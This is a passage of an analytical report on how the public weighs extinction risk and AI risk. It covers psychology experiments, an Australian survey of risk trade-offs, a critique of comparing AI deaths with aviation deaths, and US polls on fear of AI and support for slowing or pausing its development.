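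### What people think of extinction itself

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked about 2,500 people (members of the British and American public, and students in Britain) how bad human extinction would be. In the first American sample, 78% called it bad. Asked how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, they gave an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

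The main experiment adapted a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because survivors could rebuild civilisation, while extinction would end the human future. Schubert and colleagues describe people who agree with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

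Most participants did not agree with him, but their answers varied a lot by scenario. The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
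| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any surviving humanity later has a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and suffering. By that measure, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people causes most of the harm that extinction would. People pay more attention to the loss of a species when the species is zebras, or when humans are sterilised rather than killed, although the sterilisation result was not statistically significant in the American sample. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. In a small group of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt.

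The test is demanding because the first difference covers 80% of humanity and the second only 20%. A participant could think that each of the last deaths was three times as bad as each of the earlier ones and still call the first difference greater. The 23% therefore put an especially high value on humanity's survival, and many of the others may give it some extra weight.

The wonderful future in the last row resembles the one that some AI developers promise. In the experiment, humanity could reach that future as long as it avoided extinction, and this prospect made extinction seem worse to participants. These developers offer such a future as the reward for taking the risk. If people believed they could have it without the risk, or by waiting for safer AI, the promise would give them a reason to refuse.

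Coleman and colleagues asked people in the United States and China how likely they thought human extinction was, from any cause. The median answer was 5% among 185 Americans surveyed in 2022 and 15% among 143 Chinese participants surveyed in 2023, though the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups thought the risk would have to be much higher before preventing extinction should be the highest priority of governments and society. The median threshold was 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

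The 30% is not a measure of acceptable risk. A person can want governments to put hospitals first and still work hard against a 5% danger, without agreeing to let anyone create a new danger of that size. The same Americans thought the world should spend a median of 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk, and guessed that it spends 2%.

People's answers about priorities are also unstable. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of the American participants agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When a later sample of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Estimates of the probability of extinction may be no more stable. Coleman and colleagues warn that these could depend heavily on the wording of the question, and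 in an older study only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. All these participants came from online panels. ORI's *The End of the World*, an American research project that began in May 2025, plans nationally representative surveys on the subject.

### Playing with extinction

Answers to a questionnaire have no financial consequences, so some psychologists have built games in which a bad choice costs the player money. Maier and colleagues had 157 people play 100 rounds of such a game. In each round, players chose between a safe lottery, with a 50% chance of winning a penny, and a risky one, with a 47.5% chance of winning ten pence and a 5% chance of "extinction". Players who went extinct could earn nothing more, and in one of the game's two versions they also lost everything they had already won.

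Players often took the risky lottery, and this was often the right choice. It paid an average of 4.75 pence, 4.25 pence more than the safe one, but carried a 5% chance of losing the rest of the game. In the version where players keep their winnings, the risk is worth taking once the remaining rounds are worth less than 85 pence, because 5% of 85 pence is 4.25 pence. The best strategy is therefore to play safe for the first 56 rounds and take the risk in each of the last 44, which leaves only about 10% of players still in the game at the end.

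In fact 23% of players survived, so as a group they were more cautious than the best strategy. But they also took risks too early. Halfway through the game, when they should still have been playing safe, they chose the risky lottery about 47% of the time. In the other version, where extinction wiped out everything, players chose it only about 10% of the time at that point. In that version 57% survived, compared with 67% under the best strategy, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

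So the players understood that extinction is worse when there is more to lose, and adjusted their choices to match. *Decision making under extinction risk* reports three experiments with the same game, in which players used fairly good strategies but made some recurring mistakes. They took more risks to win back losses and gave too little weight to what they could still earn if they survived. The second mistake resembles the neglect of the long-term future that Schubert and colleagues found.

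A game like this can show whether people reason well about a loss that ends all later gains, but not whether they would gamble with humanity. The players knew the exact odds, risked only their own small winnings and were paid for taking part even if they went extinct in the game. Their choices affected nobody else, so they had no reason to ask whether they had a right to take the risk.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested something closer to a public decision. Participants imagined running an organisation that had $100 million to spend on three independent threats to humanity. Humanity has to survive all three, so its overall chance of survival is the three separate chances multiplied together. This means that a small improvement against one threat can raise the overall chance more than a large improvement against another. For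 example, suppose there are only two threats, and humanity has a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second. Adding five points to the first, to make it 9%, gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while adding 40 points to the second, to make it 80%, gives only 3.2%.

Participants spread the money too evenly. They noticed which threats were cheap to reduce, but gave far too little weight to how deadly each threat was. Most people have probably never faced a problem like this, and the error is weak evidence of what they value. It does suggest even someone who badly wants humanity to survive may choose the wrong way to protect it.

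### Errors or values

If people misjudge risks this badly, perhaps experts should correct them or decide without them. *Risk within reason* (1990), by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, roughly favors correcting them. It calls society's system for managing risk "deeply flawed" and argues that the system often puts too much weight on unlikely but striking dangers, such as terrorism or traces of carcinogens, and on new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while doing too little about cars and diet. This matters because money spent on the wrong danger could have saved lives elsewhere.

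Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) asked in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* whether their charge was true. Slovic answered that lay people sometimes lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do. A count of expected deaths leaves out whether the victims chose the danger, whether they could control it and whether someone else got the benefits. The League members were not making a mistake about numbers when they cared about these things.

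Two legal scholars defend some of these concerns as matters of principle. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, sets out the view that risk raises the question of what people owe one another, including on what terms some may expose others to danger. Geistfeld (2001) argues that when people have not consented to a risk, their safety deserves more weight than the ordinary economic interests of whoever imposes it. He thinks cost-benefit analysis can include this extra weight, so a regulator could use it and still treat people fairly.

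In principle, experts can correct people's factual mistakes without trying to change their values. If a man opposes a nuclear plant because he thinks it kills thousands of people every year, experts should tell him that it does not. If he still objects because the plant's owners never asked him, accident statistics are irrelevant to his complaint. Some of the habits described above are much harder to defend as expressions of people's values. Nobody's values require them to treat 200,000 birds as worth barely more than 2,000, and people who ignore the difference between a 1% risk and a 20% risk would probably be embarrassed if someone pointed it out.

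Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching several hundred Americans to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences, and 85% of them got at least two of three practice problems right. The training lowered their median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%, but it did not change how high the risk had to be for them to make preventing extinction the top priority, or the priority they actually gave it. Perhaps they did not see how to apply the lesson, or their priorities had never depended on such a calculation.

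AI researchers' estimates of the risk from AI also vary so widely that a member of the public who puts it at 5% is well within the range of expert opinion. By contrast, a nuclear engineer could show a worried neighbour how often reactors had failed.

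## Surveys that put the gamble to people

Polls about AI usually ask how worried people are or how likely they think a disaster is. To find out how much risk people would accept, a researcher has to tell them the odds and what they would get in return. The University of Queensland did this in its 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from AI, which questioned 933 Australians. The psychologist Michael Noetel reported the main results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

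Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Ninety-four percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

The survey's technical report dates from 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel's summary leaves out the exact wording of the questions, how the university recruited and weighted the sample, and how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The last omission matters most, because people may accept a 1% risk of a terrible pandemic but refuse a 1% risk of extinction.

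For an earlier round in January and February 2024, the university recruited 1,141 adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age group and state. It then used census data to adjust the results for sex, age, state and education. This can correct for having too few older people in the sample, for example, but not for any difference in outlook between people who join survey panels and people who don't. If the 933 respondents of 2025 were a simple random sample, the margin of error on a result of 50% would be about three percentage points.

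An effective altruism fund paid for the 2024 round, and many people in that movement see extinction from AI as one of the world's most urgent problems. This is a reason to look closely at the wording, though it doesn't make the results wrong. After that round, a member of the team said they didn't know whether making the trade-offs clearer in the questions would have changed the answers. The 2025 questions about benefits and delays partly test this.

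### Who would take a 1% risk

If half of the respondents refuse a 1% risk, the median Faust parameter for this benefit is around 1%. Noetel doesn't say whether the other respondents would accept 1% and nothing higher, whether some would accept 20%, or whether some were undecided.

The average limit depends almost entirely on these people. Suppose everyone who refused 1% would accept no risk. If all the others would accept at most 1%, the average limit is 0.5%. If a fifth of the whole sample would instead accept up to 20%, the average is above 4%. In a vote, though, someone who would accept 20% counts no more than someone who would accept 1%. A vote on a 1% risk would be too close to call, and a vote on a 2% risk would probably fail, since some of the people who accept 1% would presumably refuse 2%.

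Noetel concludes that even a 2% risk, the lowest expert estimate he cites, is far beyond what the public will tolerate. His results show only that about half the public would refuse such a risk, not how much risk the other half would tolerate.

Häggström guessed that the average person would reject a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. Half of these Australians rejected a 1% risk for a much smaller benefit, and some of them might have accepted it for a larger one. But those who accepted the risk may have had in mind a catastrophe that most people survive, and some of them might have rejected a clear risk of extinction.

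Half the respondents turned down a gamble that would, on average, have lengthened their lives. Someone with 40 years left who takes a 1% risk of immediate death in return for 20 more years can expect to live another 0.99 × 60, or 59.4, years. Bostrom's simple life-expectancy test would justify taking a risk of up to 33%. Jones's model gives a lower limit. If γ is 2, AI adds nothing to economic growth, and the average life in the model rises from 100 years to 120, the model's total rises from 325 to 355.7. The highest acceptable risk is then about 8.6%, not counting any benefit from solving climate change.

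People who refuse 1% may care about something that these models leave out, such as their children's future or whether it is wrong to expose other people to danger. Or they may not have believed the offer. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to make sure AI is safe, so many could have suspected that the real risk was above 1% or that the benefits would never arrive. Others may dread a catastrophe so much that they hardly notice the odds. The reason matters for policy because a person who distrusts the companies might accept the same 1% if an independent regulator vouched for it, but someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives would not.

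Temperament probably explains some of the disagreement. *Support for AI Development* (2024) compared people's support for developing AI with how willing they said they were to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point of willingness was associated with about 0.2 points more support, so the most willing respondents were about two points more supportive than the least willing. But the question was about risks in a person's own life, and someone who takes those readily may still be unwilling to risk other people's lives.

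The answers about aviation and about the 1% risk are hard to reconcile. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, so a 1% chance of dying equals the risk of 300,000 flights. Perhaps people pictured a chatbot or a medical program when they thought about safety standards, and a transformed world when they thought about longer lives. They could also say that AI should be as safe as an airliner without giving anything up, whereas the 1% question involved a trade-off, so it is better evidence of what they would tolerate.

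### What a year of waiting is worth

The questions about delay give a rough estimate of how much risk reduction people require for each year of waiting. People who would wait 10 years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5% accept a reduction of 0.45 percentage points per year. If the 50-year question offered the same cut, people who would wait that long accept 0.09 points per year. Both figures are upper limits, because these people might have accepted a smaller reduction.

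The table compares these limits with the figures from the online debate about pausing AI and with a simple count of deaths.

| Basis of the figure | Drop in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| One debater's guess at common sense | About 1 percentage point |
| AI would prevent every death, and all deaths count equally | 0.8 points |
| 10-year delay (80% of the Australians would support it) | 0.45 points or less |
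| Another debater's own figure | 0.1 points |
| 50-year delay (a majority would support it) | 0.09 points or less |
| A guess in the same debate at what society would endorse | 0.01 points |

Taken at face value, the answers contradict the guess of 1 point per year. Anyone who wanted that much would demand a 10-point reduction for a 10-year delay, which is twice the entire risk in the question. The 50-year answer is very close to 0.1 points per year, but it is just as consistent with 0.01. Researchers would have to offer a much smaller reduction to tell these two apart, such as half a point for a 10-year delay.

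The debater who guessed 1 point based the guess on what people do rather than what they say. Societies spend far more on healthcare and medical research than on preventing extinction, and they run up debts and have fewer children, which suggests that they care more about people alive now than about the distant future. The debater who favoured 0.1 replied that, by the same reasoning, people hardly mind dying of old age, since they spend so little on research into ageing, but later conceded that much ordinary medicine serves the same purpose as that research. Spending is poor evidence for either position because few voters have ever had a chance to buy a known reduction in extinction risk.

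A stronger objection is that the question about delay, as Noetel describes it, didn't mention anything people would lose by waiting, so the answers may not show how much risk they would accept to avoid a year's delay. If AI could prevent all deaths, a 10-year delay would mean about 620 million more deaths. The lower risk would save an expected 360 million lives, even assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone. Respondents who were told this might have been less willing to wait, although many probably wouldn't have believed that AI could prevent all deaths.

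Some respondents may not want advanced AI at all, so a delay would be no sacrifice for them. In the 2024 round, about four in ten Australians supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it. If 30% of the 2025 sample were opponents and all of them backed both delays, support for the 10-year delay among everyone else would be about 71%. But if only just over half of the whole sample supported the 50-year delay, fewer than a third of the others would have supported it, so most people who don't oppose AI might have rejected the longer delay.

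Many of the people who said they would support a 50-year wait would also die before it ended. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren. They may also have paid little attention to the number of years, much as people offered about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000. If so, dividing 4.5 by 50 gives a figure that is more precise than their answers support.

Supporting a delay does not mean consenting to the risk that remains after it. A 0.5% risk of killing 8 billion people still amounts to 40 million expected deaths, and some people who would wait 10 years for the risk to fall that low may think nobody should go ahead even then.

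### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

In his headline, Noetel compares the aviation-level safety the public wants with experts' forecasts for AI. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, and he writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier, or 30,000 times according to AI experts. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, which matches his image of five Dreamliners (large airliners) crashing every day with about 330 people on each. He cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, but gives no death toll and does not show how he reached 4,000.

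At 600,000 deaths a year, 45 million people would die over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening would have to kill 2.25 billion people, a little over a quarter of humanity, to produce as many expected deaths. That would be an odd number to choose, because forecasters more often ask about the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or of everyone.

A mixture of those two outcomes fits much better. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a median chance of about 2.1% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 0.38% that it would cause human extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths. The remaining 1.75% chance, counted as a tenth of humanity dying, adds 14 million. The total of 44 million is about 592,000 a year, or 3,900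 times aviation's annual death toll.

The AI experts in the same tournament put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% and of extinction at 3%, which gives a multiple of about 28,000 by the same method. Both results are close to Noetel's figures after rounding, so the team probably used this method.

| Forecast | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% by 2100, a tenth of humanity dies | 213,000 | 1,400 |
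| 2% by 2100, everyone dies | 2.1 million | 14,000 |
| Superforecasters, both outcomes combined | 592,000 | 3,900 |
| AI experts, both outcomes combined | 4.2 million | 28,000 |
| 10% within five years, a million people die | 20,000 | 130 |

The last row is based on the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Noetel told UQ News (2026) that its experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes in the next five years. The multiple falls to 130, even though this risk is higher and sooner than 2% by 2100, because the survey uses a much lower threshold of a million deaths. The assumed death toll affects the multiple far more than the difference between 2% and 10% does.

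The image of daily crashes is partly misleading because crashes would kill people steadily, whereas the superforecasters gave about a 98% chance that no such catastrophe would happen by 2100 and a small chance of an enormous one. Noetel calls this the risk that Australians "currently face", but the figure is an average over 75 years, and much of the danger presumably comes from AI that nobody has built yet. The 600,000 deaths are also based on forecasters' judgment, whereas aviation's 150 are recorded.

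The comparison also doesn't account for how many people are exposed. At 1 death per 30 million passenger journeys, 150 deaths a year imply 4.5 billion journeys. Spreading 600,000 deaths over 8 billion people gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000, the same as taking six flights a day. That is slightly below the limit of 1 in 10,000 that Britain's safety regulator applies to people living near a hazardous plant. So the multiple is large partly because flying is very safe. But regulators are much stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once, whereas the comparison treats the end of humanity as no worse than the same expected number of deaths in separate crashes.

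Even so, the gap doesn't depend on Noetel's choice of forecast. If the chance of extinction by 2100 were only 0.01%, the top of LeCun's range for p(doom), expected deaths would still be about 70 times those from aviation. They would fall to aviation's level only if the chance were about 1 in 700,000.

It is less clear that the public has demanded a limit of this kind. People who want AI to be as safe as flying may be thinking of inspections, licensed operators and independent accident investigators rather than a specific number of deaths. Nine in ten respondents said safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust. A government could introduce all of these without showing that the risk had fallen to that of an airline flight.

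### What other surveys leave out

Other researchers have asked about the same dangers without presenting people with a trade-off. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed American voters and experts, who used sliders to rate how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two and how much extinction would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They also chose whether to speed up AI progress, keep the current pace, slow down or pause indefinitely. The options did not state how much each choice would change the risk, and no question asked what probability of extinction respondents would accept.

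Researchers could learn something about people's tolerance for risk by combining such answers. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and still wants faster progress seems willing to accept that risk, unless she thinks faster progress would make AI safer, perhaps by keeping it out of a rival's hands. The answers of a person who wants a pause are harder to interpret, because she may be worried about her job rather than extinction.

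When a survey doesn't state the odds, its answers also mix how much risk people would accept with how much they expect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the estimates of a Harvard audience before it heard a discussion of the subject. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 50.5%, and the median fell between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The two groups are not closely comparable, because the audience had chosen to attend and the question differed slightly. But if everyone in both groups would accept a risk of up to 10%, most of the audience would want to stop AI and most of the researchers would want to go ahead, because their forecasts differ.

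The Queensland researchers tried to avoid this problem by stating the odds, but this could work only with respondents who accepted those odds. In the 2024 round, about one in three Australians thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and people with that view may find a risk of 1% or 5% too low to believe.

Another common approach is to make people choose between two broad aims. In the 2025 survey, 72% of respondents wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), based on 2,010 Australian adults, found that 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones. Minderoo got that result by removing the option of a balanced approach, which was the most popular answer when people could choose it. These results show which way people lean when they have to choose, but not how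 much they would give up. For example, they don't show whether someone who wants strict rules would still want them if they delayed a cancer treatment by 10 years.

| Survey | Odds given to respondents | What they would gain or give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland, 2025 | 1% risk of catastrophe | Gain a solution to climate change and 20 years of life | Half refuse |
| Queensland, 2025 | Risk falls from 5% to 0.5% | Wait 10 years for advanced AI | 80% support |
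| Queensland, 2025 | Probably the same | Wait 50 years | A majority support |
| Coleman and colleagues, 2022, United States | None; respondents name a risk | Nothing stated | Preventing extinction becomes the top priority at a median risk of 30% |
| Minderoo, 2026 | None | Nothing stated | 69% choose strict rules over minimal ones |

Only the Queensland questions in this table set stated odds against a benefit or a delay, so the table's evidence on that trade-off comes from one sample in one rich country. Australians already live long and comfortable lives, and in Jones's model, poorer people have more reason to gamble on faster growth. A survey in India or Nigeria might find that far fewer people refuse the gamble. It might also find that more people refuse, if they expected the benefits to go to someone else.

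The survey also combined two different benefits in one offer. A 25-year-old might take the risk for the climate, and a 75-year-old for the extra 20 years. Researchers could separate these motives by offering different groups different benefits, and could find out how much risk the more tolerant half would accept by raising it from 0.1% to 1%, 5% and 20%. A larger study need not be expensive. The first Australian round took three people about two weeks full-time, and the team expected that repeating it in another country would cost little more, though they thought a representative sample would be harder to reach where fewer people can read.

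## What national polls say about fear, pace and pauses

The Queensland researchers told people the odds and asked whether they would accept them. National pollsters usually ask simpler questions about how worried people are and how fast AI should advance. Most of the recent polls come from the United States, where several pollsters took up the subject in the weeks after Coxon's resignation.

### How many people fear the worst

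The London firm Public First began polling 2,064 American adults online for Politico five days after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

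Two other polls asked specifically about extinction. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos, 33% of Americans said the growth of AI carried a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Months before Coxon resigned, a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument found that 27% thought extinction was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

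| Pollster and date (2026) | What people judged | Strongest answers | Including milder worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction because of AI | 27% likely | Not reported |
| Public First, September | AI destroying humanity | 37% significant risk or almost certain | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | AI threatening human survival | 38% very concerned | 73% |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Extinction due to AI | 33% high risk | Not reported |

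Judging by the strongest answers in each poll, between a quarter and two fifths of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, which is a fairly narrow range given how much the questions differ. The larger figures in headlines include people with milder worries. Of the 73% who were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, nearly half were only somewhat concerned.

Americans more often expect harms other than extinction. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Extinction came last among the risks reported. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Some of the 73% who feared for human survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists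 using AI, rather than of a superintelligence acting on its own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* also reports that voters asked to choose tend to worry more about economic disruption than about a loss of human control. The foundation is a think tank that favours technological progress, but Ipsos found much the same order.

Democrats are generally more worried than Republicans. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was smaller in Public First's poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought the destruction of humanity almost certain.

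### Whether the fear is growing

Comparing answers to different pollsters' questions can produce very different trends. In May 2023, 54% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would threaten humanity and 31% that it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that about six in ten saw a threat. In March 2025, YouGov found that only 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. Someone who compared that 37% with Quinnipiac's 73% from 18 months later would conclude that fear had doubled, while someone who started from the 2023 polls would see a modest rise. But a threat to humanity could mean mass unemployment, and people can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without expecting it.

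Repeating the same question with the same pollster gives a better measure of change. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), from the Australian research company Roy Morgan, reports that 25% of respondents in October 2025 said AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", up from 20% in 2023. The 2025 poll surveyed 3,543 adults by text message, and the margin of error for that answer is about 1.4 points. If the 2023 sample had at least 1,000 people, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

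Oddly, 75% answered no, though anyone who puts the chance of extinction at even 1% should, strictly speaking, agree that AI presents a risk. Most respondents probably took the question to mean a serious risk, so some of those who said no may still think extinction is possible.

Roy Morgan's results also show that fear of extinction is distinct from a general dislike of AI. Australians aged 65 and over were the most likely to think that AI creates more problems than it solves (68%) and the least likely to see a risk of extinction (21%). Concern about extinction was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 32%.

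In the clearest repeated US poll question, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac in April 2025 that AI would do them more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure rose to 55% in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports, and was 53% in September. Americans were using AI more by March, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the earlier rise. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that month that 51% had used it to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year before.

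The warnings of September 2026 did not noticeably change that figure. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be due to chance. The warnings may still have made people think extinction was more likely, which neither question measured.

### Most people want AI to slow down

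Opinion on the pace of AI also changed little during 2026. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans in that poll thought it was too fast. A May poll by The Economist and YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*.

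Polls found majority support for slowing AI development as early as 2023. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a YouGov poll of 1,001 people from that year, in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, commissioned the poll, but pollsters without that interest have found similar majorities.

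What people want done about it depends much more on the choices a pollster gives them.

| Poll | Choices | Stop or pause | Slow or careful | Continue or go fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | A pause until AI is proven safe, as a separate question | 64% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Public First, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% | Not offered | 31% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options | 30% | 47% | 23% chose the other options or none |
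| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing down is good or bad | Not offered | 55% good | 13% bad |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Slowly and right, or quickly with mistakes | Not offered | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful, or rapid to stay ahead of countries like China | Not offered | About 80% | About 20% |

Quinnipiac's question about what American AI companies should do offered the most informative choices in the table. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and a larger share, 47%, wanted them to slow down. The total, 77%, matches the share who preferred slow development in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and is close to the eight in ten in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about a third were unsure or didn't answer, but 81% of those with an opinion thought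 slowing down would be good. So nearly four in five Americans with a view lean towards caution.

Even very worried people often prefer the middle course. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% of adults were very concerned about human survival but only 30% wanted to stop, so at least 8% were very concerned and did not choose to stop.

A stop also has to be temporary to win broad support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because of competition with China and hopes for medicine. The stop in Quinnipiac's question would last only until someone could evaluate the systems, which probably explains much of its greater support.

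Public First gave respondents two longer options. One was that AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, and the other was that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. People who find today's chatbots useless but fear what comes next might have hesitated to choose the first. According to The Blaze, 22% of respondents didn't know.

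### Polls with an interest in the answer

The highest figure for a pause comes from an organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. After reading short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Unlike Quinnipiac's respondents, they did not have to choose between the two, and if everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both.

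The institute's stake in the issue does not seem to explain the 73%, since Fox News and Axios found slightly more support for caution. The 64% for a pause is harder to trust because it is 16 points above Public First's result. The gap might come from the year between the polls or from the benefits mentioned in Public First's alternative, but other sponsors would be wise to repeat the institute's question before anyone relies on the 64%.

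The institute also asked about AI at the level of human experts. Forty percent wanted development halted until it is proven safe and controllable, and just 5% wanted such AI as quickly as possible. Only 17% thought nobody should ever develop it, even though the survey was by a group that wants strict limits.

A newer survey found more opposition to superintelligence. In late September 2026, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Sixty-one percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that the survey was Bryson Gillette's own. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had hired Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications strategy firm, to run the previous year's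 survey.

The 58% is compatible with the CBS result. A person who wants better software for reading X-rays may reject a complete stop to AI development and still oppose superintelligence, the particular system that people like Soares and Hubinger fear. Polls about "AI" in general cannot separate these two views.

### What people would give up

Some pollsters mention a drawback of slowing down, and support barely falls. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were against. But nearly two thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and most of them probably wouldn't see a delay as a drawback.

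Falling behind a rival is a more serious drawback of slowing down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes another poll for the AI Policy Institute, from June 2024, in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to moving as fast as possible to be first. The careful option included a popular aim, keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Despite the support for caution, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded that people did not see stopping AI as an option and wanted a "third way" between a halt and free rein for industry.

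China therefore seems to matter more to people's views on stopping than to their views on slowing down. This makes sense if they believe that a country can be careful and stay competitive but would fall behind if it stopped. None of these pollsters told respondents how far the United States would fall behind, so a majority for caution might shrink if people were told that caution would let China lead in AI for five years.

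None of them measured what probability of disaster people would accept, either. The Australian trade-off questions of 2025 did, but these American polls used words such as "safe" and "evaluated" without specifying a limit. Suppose an independent body evaluated a new system and put its chance of causing extinction at 1%. Of two people who had told Quinnipiac they wanted a stop until such an evaluation, one might be satisfied and the other might think the figure outrageous. A demand for proof that AI is safe is just as vague. Taken literally, it would rule out any risk, but most people fly even though nobody proves airliners safe in that sense.

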